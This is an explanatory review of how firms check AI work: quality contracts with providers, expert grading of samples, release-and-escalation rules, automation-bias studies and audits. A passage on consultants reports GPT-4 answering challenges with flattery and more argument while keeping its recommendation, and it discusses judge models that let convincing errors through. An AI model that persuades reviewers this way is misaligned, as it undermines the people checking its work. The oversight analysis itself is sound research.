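An AI provider can save effort too, because a customer who pays for its best model can't easily tell whether a cheaper one wrote the answer. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) studies contracts that tie the provider's payment to quality. The customer first does a cheap, rough check, such as looking at the length of an answer or running a few software tests. Depending on the result, the customer may then pay for a thorough inspection. The provider's payment depends on what the checks find.

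Inspection can use up everything the customer would gain. In one example, an answer from the good model is worth $2 to the customer and costs the provider $1, while an answer from the cheap model is worth nothing and costs nothing. The rough check reveals nothing, and a thorough inspection costs $1. To get the good model, the customer has to spend $1 on inspection and pay the provider $1, which together equal the answer's full value.

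Inspecting at random could solve this, but only if the customer carries out the inspections. If the customer inspects one answer in ten and pays $10 for each good one it finds, the provider still earns $1 per answer on average, and inspection costs only 10 cents. The customer keeps 90 cents. In theory, the customer can keep cutting the inspection rate and raising the payment until inspection costs almost nothing. But a customer who owes $10 only after inspecting has a strong reason not to inspect, and the provider may not be able to prove that the customer skipped an inspection.

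Saig and colleagues therefore consider contracts in which the customer can't commit to an inspection rate, or in which inspection can only lower the payment. Under the second rule, random inspection doesn't help in this example, though in other cases it does. Firms may also break their promises about planted errors. A firm that promises a large reward for rare catches saves money by planting fewer errors than it announced, and checkers who suspect this will look less carefully.

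Paying for inspected quality should be easier where quality is easy to measure. *AI Agents and Consulting Service Pricing* (2026) argues that AI at first widens the gap between what a consultancy and its client know about the work, and later makes results easier to measure and pay for. The argument is theoretical and draws on conversations with three executives at Accenture, a large consultancy.

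### When to drop the checker

Planted errors give the checker a reason to look carefully, but they don't make the AI's own errors more common. At an error rate of 0.1%, the $1 check finds one of the two real errors in every 2,000 items, so each catch costs $2,000. At an error rate of 1%, each catch costs $200. The firm should drop the checker if an error costs it less than a catch does.

A firm that can only pay for right outputs would stop checking much earlier. At a 0.1% error rate, it pays the checker $1,999 per item, or about $4 million per error caught, so it would drop the checker whenever an error costs less than $4 million. Checking is worth the effort for any error that costs more than $2,000. The main harm from the paradox is the worthwhile checking that is lost when an error costs between these two amounts. A firm that bears only part of the cost of an error will drop the checker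 even sooner.

The firm can choose which items people check. Agarwal and colleagues found that the best policy in their fact-checking data let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and left the uncertain ones to people. In Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon also recommends making inspection quicker, for example by using other AI tools to help people audit the output. If a better interface halves the effort of a check, every reward in the table above also halves, and checking becomes worthwhile for the firm at half the error rate.

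Dropping the checker does harm later, because people who no longer do the work lose the skill to take over when the AI fails. *The Institutional Window* (2026) models this loss by assuming that people learn from a case only when the AI gets it wrong. If people learn as much from one failure as they forget by leaving one case to the AI, they have to work 91% of cases themselves to stay in practice when the AI fails 10% of the time, and 99% when it fails 1% of the time. The AI then saves almost nothing. Under the less harsh assumption that checking a correct output teaches half as much as finding an error, the share is about two thirds in both cases. Either way, occasional checking probably won't preserve the skill, and a firm that needs people who can take over may have to pay for practice separately.

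A firm that stops checking its AI's work is still liable for the errors, as Air Canada was for its chatbot's. Some professionals can't stop checking. A lawyer who signs a brief, for example, must check it however good the AI is. In *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, De Chiara, Manna and Singh ask whether the law should hold the firm that operates an AI liable or the developer. They find that making the operator liable can be desirable only if it leads the operator to monitor the AI, so the best rule may change as the technology improves. If an error costs $1,500 and catching one costs $2,000, a liable firm will pay for the errors instead of looking for them. It might then be better to hold the developer liable, since the developer can make the errors rarer.

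A firm can also keep a checker in name only. Someone who approves 500 items a day from an AI that is wrong 0.1% of the time will get a wrong one about every other day, and will probably miss it without a reward for finding it. The firm pays a salary for little protection, and the checker may take the blame for an error that the firm gave them no reason to look for.

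## Testing, escalation rules and correcting beliefs

A firm can learn which of the AI's work needs checking by having its own experts grade a sample of it. Paying people to check more carefully doesn't provide that information. The firm can then use the grades to set a rule for which work goes out unchecked and which goes to a person. It can also let workers decide what to check and try to correct their beliefs. The evidence for testing is better than the evidence for correcting beliefs, though most of both comes from experiments rather than firms.

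### Grading a sample

In the first section's example, the AI should do a task if its competence exceeds 0.81. Suppose experts grade 50 of its outputs and find 45 right. The best estimate of its competence is 0.90, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.78 to 0.97, so the firm can't be sure that the AI clears the cutoff. If the experts grade 200 and find 180 right, the interval narrows to between 0.85 and 0.94. The smaller sample may still be good enough, because using an AI with a competence of 0.78 loses the firm $6 a task, whereas rejecting one with a competence of 0.90 loses $18.

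A firm needs to grade many more answers when errors are expensive. Suppose it will release answers unchecked only if fewer than 5% are wrong, and accepts a 10% risk of approving an AI that doesn't meet this standard. If experts grade 45 answers and find no errors, the AI passes, because an AI that is wrong 5% of the time has slightly less than a 10% chance of getting all 45 right. With one error the firm needs 77 graded answers, and with two it needs 105.

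A good AI can easily fail a small test. One that is wrong 3% of the time has only a one-in-four chance of getting 45 answers in a row right. The table shows how many answers the firm must grade to have a 90% chance of approving an AI that deserves it.

| AI's true error rate (limit 5%) | Graded answers needed |
| --- | --- |
| 1% | 105 |
| 3% | about 630 |
| 4% | about 2,900 |

An AI just inside the limit is therefore very expensive to approve.

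### Releasing some answers and escalating the rest

An AI that fails the test overall may still be reliable on part of the work. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, give a method for finding that part. They study systems in which one AI model, the generator, writes an answer and a second, the verifier, scores it from 0 to 1. If the score is too low, the generator revises its answer using the verifier's comments. The firm chooses the passing score and the maximum number of attempts. It releases the first answer that passes and escalates the task to a person if none does.

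Before using the system, the firm runs it on pilot tasks, picking one of the candidate pass marks at random for each task. An expert grades the first answer that passes, by the standard they would apply to their own work. After experts have graded a set number of answers, the firm tests every combination of pass mark and attempt limit as described above. It picks the combination that released the largest share of tasks among those that pass the test, or has people do all the tasks if none does.

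Testing many rules at once makes it more likely that a bad one passes. A firm that tested 30 bad rules, each with a 10% chance of passing, would approve three on average. Cho and Sun therefore split the 10% risk between the rules. With three pass marks and up to ten attempts, a rule that allows all ten attempts then needs 88 graded answers without an error to be sure of passing, instead of 45.

The result is a guarantee that, with a probability of at least 90%, the firm's final rule has an error rate of no more than 5% among released answers. This holds for any generator and verifier, even if the verifier's scores are meaningless. But the AI must stay the same after the test, and later tasks must resemble the pilot tasks. The guarantee also covers only the average error rate. The rule would still meet the 5% limit if the error rate were 1% on nine tenths of the released answers and 41% on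 the rest. A firm that suspects such a difference between two kinds of task has to test them separately.

Cho and Sun tested the method on 8,495 questions about financial reports, with GPT-5.4 mini as the generator and GPT-6 Luna as the verifier. The generator got 53.6% right on the first attempt and 88.7% by the tenth. For comparison, they also tried releasing an answer once the verifier had given high scores several times in a row, with no expert grading.

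| Release rule | Share of tasks released | Errors among released answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score of at least 0.90, three times running | 86.9% | 8.2% |
| Score of at least 0.95, five times running | 76.9% | 5.7% |
| Score of 1.00, three times running | 1.3% | 0% |
| Chosen after experts grade 1,000 answers | 2.5% | 1.2% |
| Chosen after experts grade 5,000 answers | 24.2% | 1.2% |

With 1,000 graded answers, the method approved no rule in 27 of 30 trials. With 5,000, it almost always chose the same rule, a single perfect score within ten attempts. That rule covers only a quarter of the work, so if grading takes as long as doing the task and the graded answers have no other use, the firm gets its time back only after about 21,000 further tasks. By then the AI company may well have replaced the model. By a rough calculation, though, only about one graded answer in eight came from the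 pass mark that proved usable. A firm that knew to test only that pass mark would probably need a few hundred graded answers.

On the 1,676 hardest questions, 800 graded answers weren't enough to approve any rule at the 5% limit, although the best rule was wrong only 1.5% of the time. At a 10% limit, the method approved that rule in 22 of 30 trials.

No method could avoid most of this grading. Cho and Sun prove this by considering two AI systems that produce identical answers and scores, one just good enough by the experts' standard and the other not. Only expert grades can tell them apart, however often the systems are run. The number of grades needed grows with the inverse square of the gap between the AI's error rate and the limit. For an AI that is wrong 3% of the time, a limit of 5%, and a 10% risk of each kind of mistake, their proof gives a lower bound of about 360 graded answers.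 The simple test in the table above needs about 630, so a better test could reduce the grading by at most somewhat less than half.

The case study used an answer key with corrections in place of experts. Human experts disagree with one another and make mistakes, and they may have a stake in the result because they do the work that the AI would take over.

### Automating, assisting or escalating

Cho and Sun's rule assigns people the tasks that the AI can't finish, but it doesn't account for whether people do them better or whether they should see the AI's answer. Agarwal and colleagues address both questions with a single measurement. Let *x* be the AI's estimate of the probability that a statement is true, and let *V*(*x*) be the share of statements that people classify correctly when they see *x*. If the estimates are calibrated, the share that the AI classifies correctly on its own is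 the larger of *x* and 1 − *x*. The firm should automate a case when that share is higher than *V*(*x*), and otherwise leave it to a person.

Economists call *V* a sufficient statistic, meaning that the firm needs to know nothing else about people to choose the best policy. *V* already includes the effects of people distrusting the AI, overrating themselves or getting lazy. Its shape also determines how much of the estimate people should see. If *V* bends upwards, with higher accuracy at the ends than in the middle, people should see the exact estimate.

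To measure *V*, Agarwal and colleagues had 1,501 people classify 30 statements each in July 2024, with GPT-4o's estimate next to every statement.

| AI's estimate that the statement is true | People who saw the estimate | AI alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.24 | 73% | 76% |
| 0.50 | 62% | 50% |
| 0.57 | 64% | 57% |
| 0.81 | 79% | 81% |

People did better than the AI when its estimate was between 0.33 and 0.69. The best policy was therefore to send those cases, about 45% of the total, to people and automate the rest. *V* also curved upwards. For two equally common cases with estimates of 0.24 and 0.81, people who saw the exact estimates would get 76% right on average. If they saw only the average, 0.525, they would get about 63% right.

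The method's main attraction is that it predicts the results of untried policies. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2024) named the policies they would test in *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration*, an amendment to the study's registered plan. They then tested all of them on 2,000 new people.

| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
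| Automate confident cases, show people the estimate on the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| Automate confident cases, show people nothing on the rest | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People decide everything and see the estimate | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three signals | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything without AI | 67.3% | 68.9% |

The predictions were never off by more than 1.6 points. When people had to make every decision, a three-level signal, like a traffic light, worked as well as the exact estimate. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that a statistical rule combining each person's answer with the AI's estimate as well as possible would be 75.3% accurate. That is barely above the accuracy of the best policy, which did not correct anyone's beliefs.

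The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see. This assumption fails if a person and an AI rely on the same evidence, as *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* also points out. In the fact-checking data the overlap was small. The largest prediction error was for people working without AI, probably because the statements GPT-4o was sure about were also a little easier for people. If a doctor and an AI read the same scan, a hospital would have to try each arrangement instead of predicting its results.

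Escalation adds little once the AI is much better than people. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that GPT-5.6 Sol with web search would classify 86.4% of the statements correctly by itself. For every 1,000 cases, the best policy would send 139 to people and gain about four more right answers. If a person's time costs $1 a case, each extra right answer costs about $35.

Escalation did somewhat better in a test on Google's Gemini models. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had an AI system and paid raters check 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers. The AI was right on 87.7% and the raters' majority vote on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the raters were right 71.3% of the time and the AI only 60.5%. Sending those sentences to the raters raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

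Jain and colleagues then gave raters ten different kinds of AI help. Showing the AI's verdict, reasoning and confidence made raters rely on the AI too much. Showing only the search results and quotations the AI had found worked best on the escalated sentences and raised overall accuracy to 91.3%. But once raters had some practice, this evidence stopped helping and the verdicts did harm, so a firm would have to repeat the comparison as its staff improve.

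These results fit those of *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis that updates itself as new studies appear. It finds that people working with AI do worse on average than the better of the two alone, by about a third of a standard deviation. One exception is *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), in which teams of people and AI models answered 81.7% of quiz questions correctly. The people alone answered just over a third correctly, and someone who always knew which of the team's AI models to pick would have got three quarters.

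### Warning, informing and training people

Many tasks never pass through a system with a release rule. When a worker opens a chatbot, the worker decides, and the firm can only try to improve the decision.

Warnings are the easiest way to try to correct people's beliefs about AI. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, compared a standard disclaimer with a series of cards explaining the risks of using chatbots for health information. Among 500 people, the cards lowered trust by almost half a standard deviation, and by more when they dealt with health specifically. They didn't make people more confident overall about when to rely on a chatbot, though people who knew more about AI gained confidence and those who don't enjoy thinking things through lost some. The study measured what people felt, not how well they chose, so the lower trust could be an improvement or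 an overcorrection. The standard disclaimer may have no effect. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) cites a randomised trial in *Medical Education* titled *"ChatGPT can make mistakes" warnings fail*.

A general warning lowers people's estimates of the AI on every task, so it can correct estimates that are too high overall but not a mistaken ranking of which tasks the AI does best. Publishing failure rates for each kind of task could correct both. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) tested this by telling some people only that an AI was 90% accurate, and others also which kinds of cases it tended to get wrong. The descriptions could raise accuracy, because people caught more of the AI's failures and relied on it more where it was strong. *AI, Take the Wheel* recommends a record of where the AI has succeeded and failed, updated as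 people work with it. People will often learn from such a record that the AI is better than they thought. In Qi and Wang's model, this can slightly lower profit when it makes people check the AI less.

Training has a weaker record. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with the option of consulting GPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Half saw unaltered advice, and half saw advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The group shown the errors scored 14 points lower after adjustment. About 70% of the doctors consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician.

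This shows that trained doctors still follow wrong advice, but the trial had no untrained doctors to compare them with, so it doesn't show that training is useless. Training may still help doctors get more out of good advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that giving doctors GPT-4 alone didn't significantly improve their reasoning in an earlier trial, and that newer work suggests larger gains when they also receive training. In the consulting experiment described earlier, however, training in writing prompts didn't help on the case that GPT-4 got wrong.

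Experience only partly protects people from following wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Some laboratory results probably exaggerate this automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker signs of it, or none, in studies where experts did tasks from their own jobs. Many of the studies that found a strong bias used online workers with no stake in the answer.

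### Explanations, stated confidence and deciding first

A firm can also change what workers see when they choose, though showing them an AI's explanations or intermediate steps doesn't reliably help them judge its answers. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered alone, then saw the AI's prediction, then its explanation. Their accuracy rose after they saw the prediction, but the explanation raised only their confidence. In *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025), 233 people checked facts with an AI that laid out its work step by step, and got 66% right, against 70% for the AI alone.

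Showing the AI's confidence helped people in the fact-checking experiment, where the researchers had calibrated it first. People also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI gave it a probability of 1 of being true than when it gave 0.5. That makes sense if the probabilities are accurate, but a firm that shows raw, uncalibrated confidence would encourage people to check less carefully in cases that need more scrutiny.

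Making people commit to an answer before they see the AI's is the best-known defence against following it blindly. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) notes that designs that force people to think help but are harder to use. They can also entrench overconfidence. In the staged experiment just described, each extra point of initial confidence cut the odds that a person would adopt a conflicting AI answer by 42%. Someone with an even chance of switching would have a 37% chance if they started out one point surer. This resistance is good if confident people are usually right, though in the fact-checking experiment, 29% of the statements that people had called definitely false were true.

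Deciding first doesn't guarantee independence either. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, people guessed before they saw the answers of two AI models, yet only 7.7% of their final answers differed from both. Almog's freelancers also chose a category first, but they rejected too many good suggestions. The same design was followed by heavy reliance in one experiment and too little in the other, so it is a poor remedy for a firm that doesn't know whether its staff rely on AI too much or too little.

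### Rollouts, logs and audits

Tests done before launch go out of date, so firms need a way to notice when the AI or the work changes. A cautious firm might first run the AI alongside its staff without using the output, then release its answers for a small share of tasks, and expand only if the error rate holds up. The trial has to be long enough to be informative, since ten right answers in a row are compatible with an error rate of up to 26%. In the mammography study, the first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

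Users are unlikely to report that an AI has become unreliable. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), people answered questions about videos with an AI's help, and in the last round a deceptive AI replaced the good one without warning. Accuracy fell to about 20% among those who hadn't watched the relevant part of the video, but participants' confidence in their answers hardly changed.

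An error log contains only the errors that someone noticed, just as doctors who learn the truth only after a biopsy don't find out whether they were right about the patients who never had one. Suppose a firm releases 10,000 answers a month and its log shows 12 errors. An expert then grades 200 randomly chosen answers and finds six wrong. That's 3%, which implies about 300 errors a month. The sample is compatible with anything from about 110 to 640, so the log is missing most of the errors even at the low end.

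Random audits can be small if their purpose is to catch a sudden decline. Suppose an AI is normally wrong 5% of the time, and an expert grades 20 random answers a week and raises an alarm if four or more are wrong. False alarms would occur about once every 14 months. If an update raised the error rate to 15%, the expert would raise the alarm within three weeks on average. Detecting a rise from 5% to 7% would take far more grading.

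The firm should also retest the AI on tasks that its rule sends to people, since a rule can preserve an old underestimate of the AI's ability just as a sceptical worker can.

Few organisations publish records of such audits. One that did was AAAI-26, a large AI conference that tried out AI reviews of submitted papers. According to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), the organisers picked 100 AI reviews at random and used software to check their 1,356 citations. The software flagged ten as doubtful or fake, but when people looked these up, only one was invented. With one bad review in a sample of 100, the true share of reviews with an invented citation could be as high as about 5%. The audit checked only whether the cited works exist. A second AI model looked for other problems in every review, but it didn't see the papers, so it couldn't check whether the criticisms were correct.

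### Reviewers whom the AI persuades

The worker who delegates a task often reviews the result too, usually in the same chat window. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes a study of 72 consultants at Boston Consulting Group who used GPT-4 on a case much like the clothing-brand case in the 2023 experiment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts. When consultants questioned GPT-4's recommendation, it usually replied with more supporting data. If they persisted, it added apologies, flattery and assurances but kept the recommendation.

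People who check an answer by asking the chatbot about it therefore get more argument rather than evidence. The researchers advise checking facts outside the chat. A separate reviewer who sees only the output and the sources isn't exposed to the chatbot's arguments, and wouldn't lose time saved by delegating if they checked the work. But the study didn't compare such reviewers with the consultants. Reviewers with no reason to look carefully also add little, so some firms might plant errors for them to find. The study used GPT-4, an old model, and newer ones may admit mistakes more readily.

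The researchers also recommend "judge agents", AI models that criticise the output of other models. Cho and Sun's verifier is a judge of this kind, and it too let through wrong answers. On the hardest questions, 13.5% of the answers that scored at least 0.90 at the first attempt were wrong, compared with 24.7% of those that reached 0.90 only after revision. Revising an answer until a judge accepts it can improve it, but also selects for mistakes that the judge can't detect. A firm has to test the judge against expert grades as well.

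Firms should grade human reviewers on both the errors they miss and the correct outputs they flag, as *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) argues. Suppose ten of 100 outputs are wrong. One reviewer flags nine of them along with 30 correct outputs, and another flags seven along with two correct ones. The first reviewer looks better if the firm counts only the errors caught. But if redoing each flagged output costs $40 and each missed error costs $200, the first reviewer costs the firm $1,760 and the second $960.

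### Which error each check corrects

| Check | Wrong level | Wrong ranking | Wrong incentive | How it fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert grading of a sample | Yes | Only between the kinds of task it separates | No | The AI or the work changes |
| Release and escalation rule | Yes | Yes, if scores separate good answers from bad | Partly, since workers no longer choose | The judge accepts convincing errors |
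| General warning | Lowers it, perhaps too far | Hardly | No | People distrust the AI where it is good |
| Failure rates by task | Yes | Yes | No | Rates go out of date |
| Training | Uncertain | Uncertain | No | Trained people still follow wrong advice |
| Deciding first | Can reduce overreliance | No | Partly, since people can't skip thinking | Overconfident people keep wrong answers |
| Random audit | Yes, if the results reach whoever decides | Only with large samples | Partly, if careless work has consequences | Small samples miss slow declines |
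| Separate reviewer | No | No | Partly | The reviewer has no reason to look |

The checks that correct rankings all need results for each kind of task, so they are the most expensive. A firm with a tight budget should therefore grade the tasks where a wrong belief would change the decision. If nobody doubts that the AI's competence on invoice entries is above 0.95, grading more of them is a waste, but if estimates of its competence on a task range from 0.6 to 0.9, it is worth grading a sample of 50.

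A release rule also stops workers from delegating to save effort, and from avoiding the AI because a boss might think less of them. It moves the incentive problem to whoever sets the acceptable error rate. A firm may set that rate too high if its customers bear most of the harm from errors. Even precise expert grading would not correct this, because it only measures whether the AI meets the rate the firm chose.
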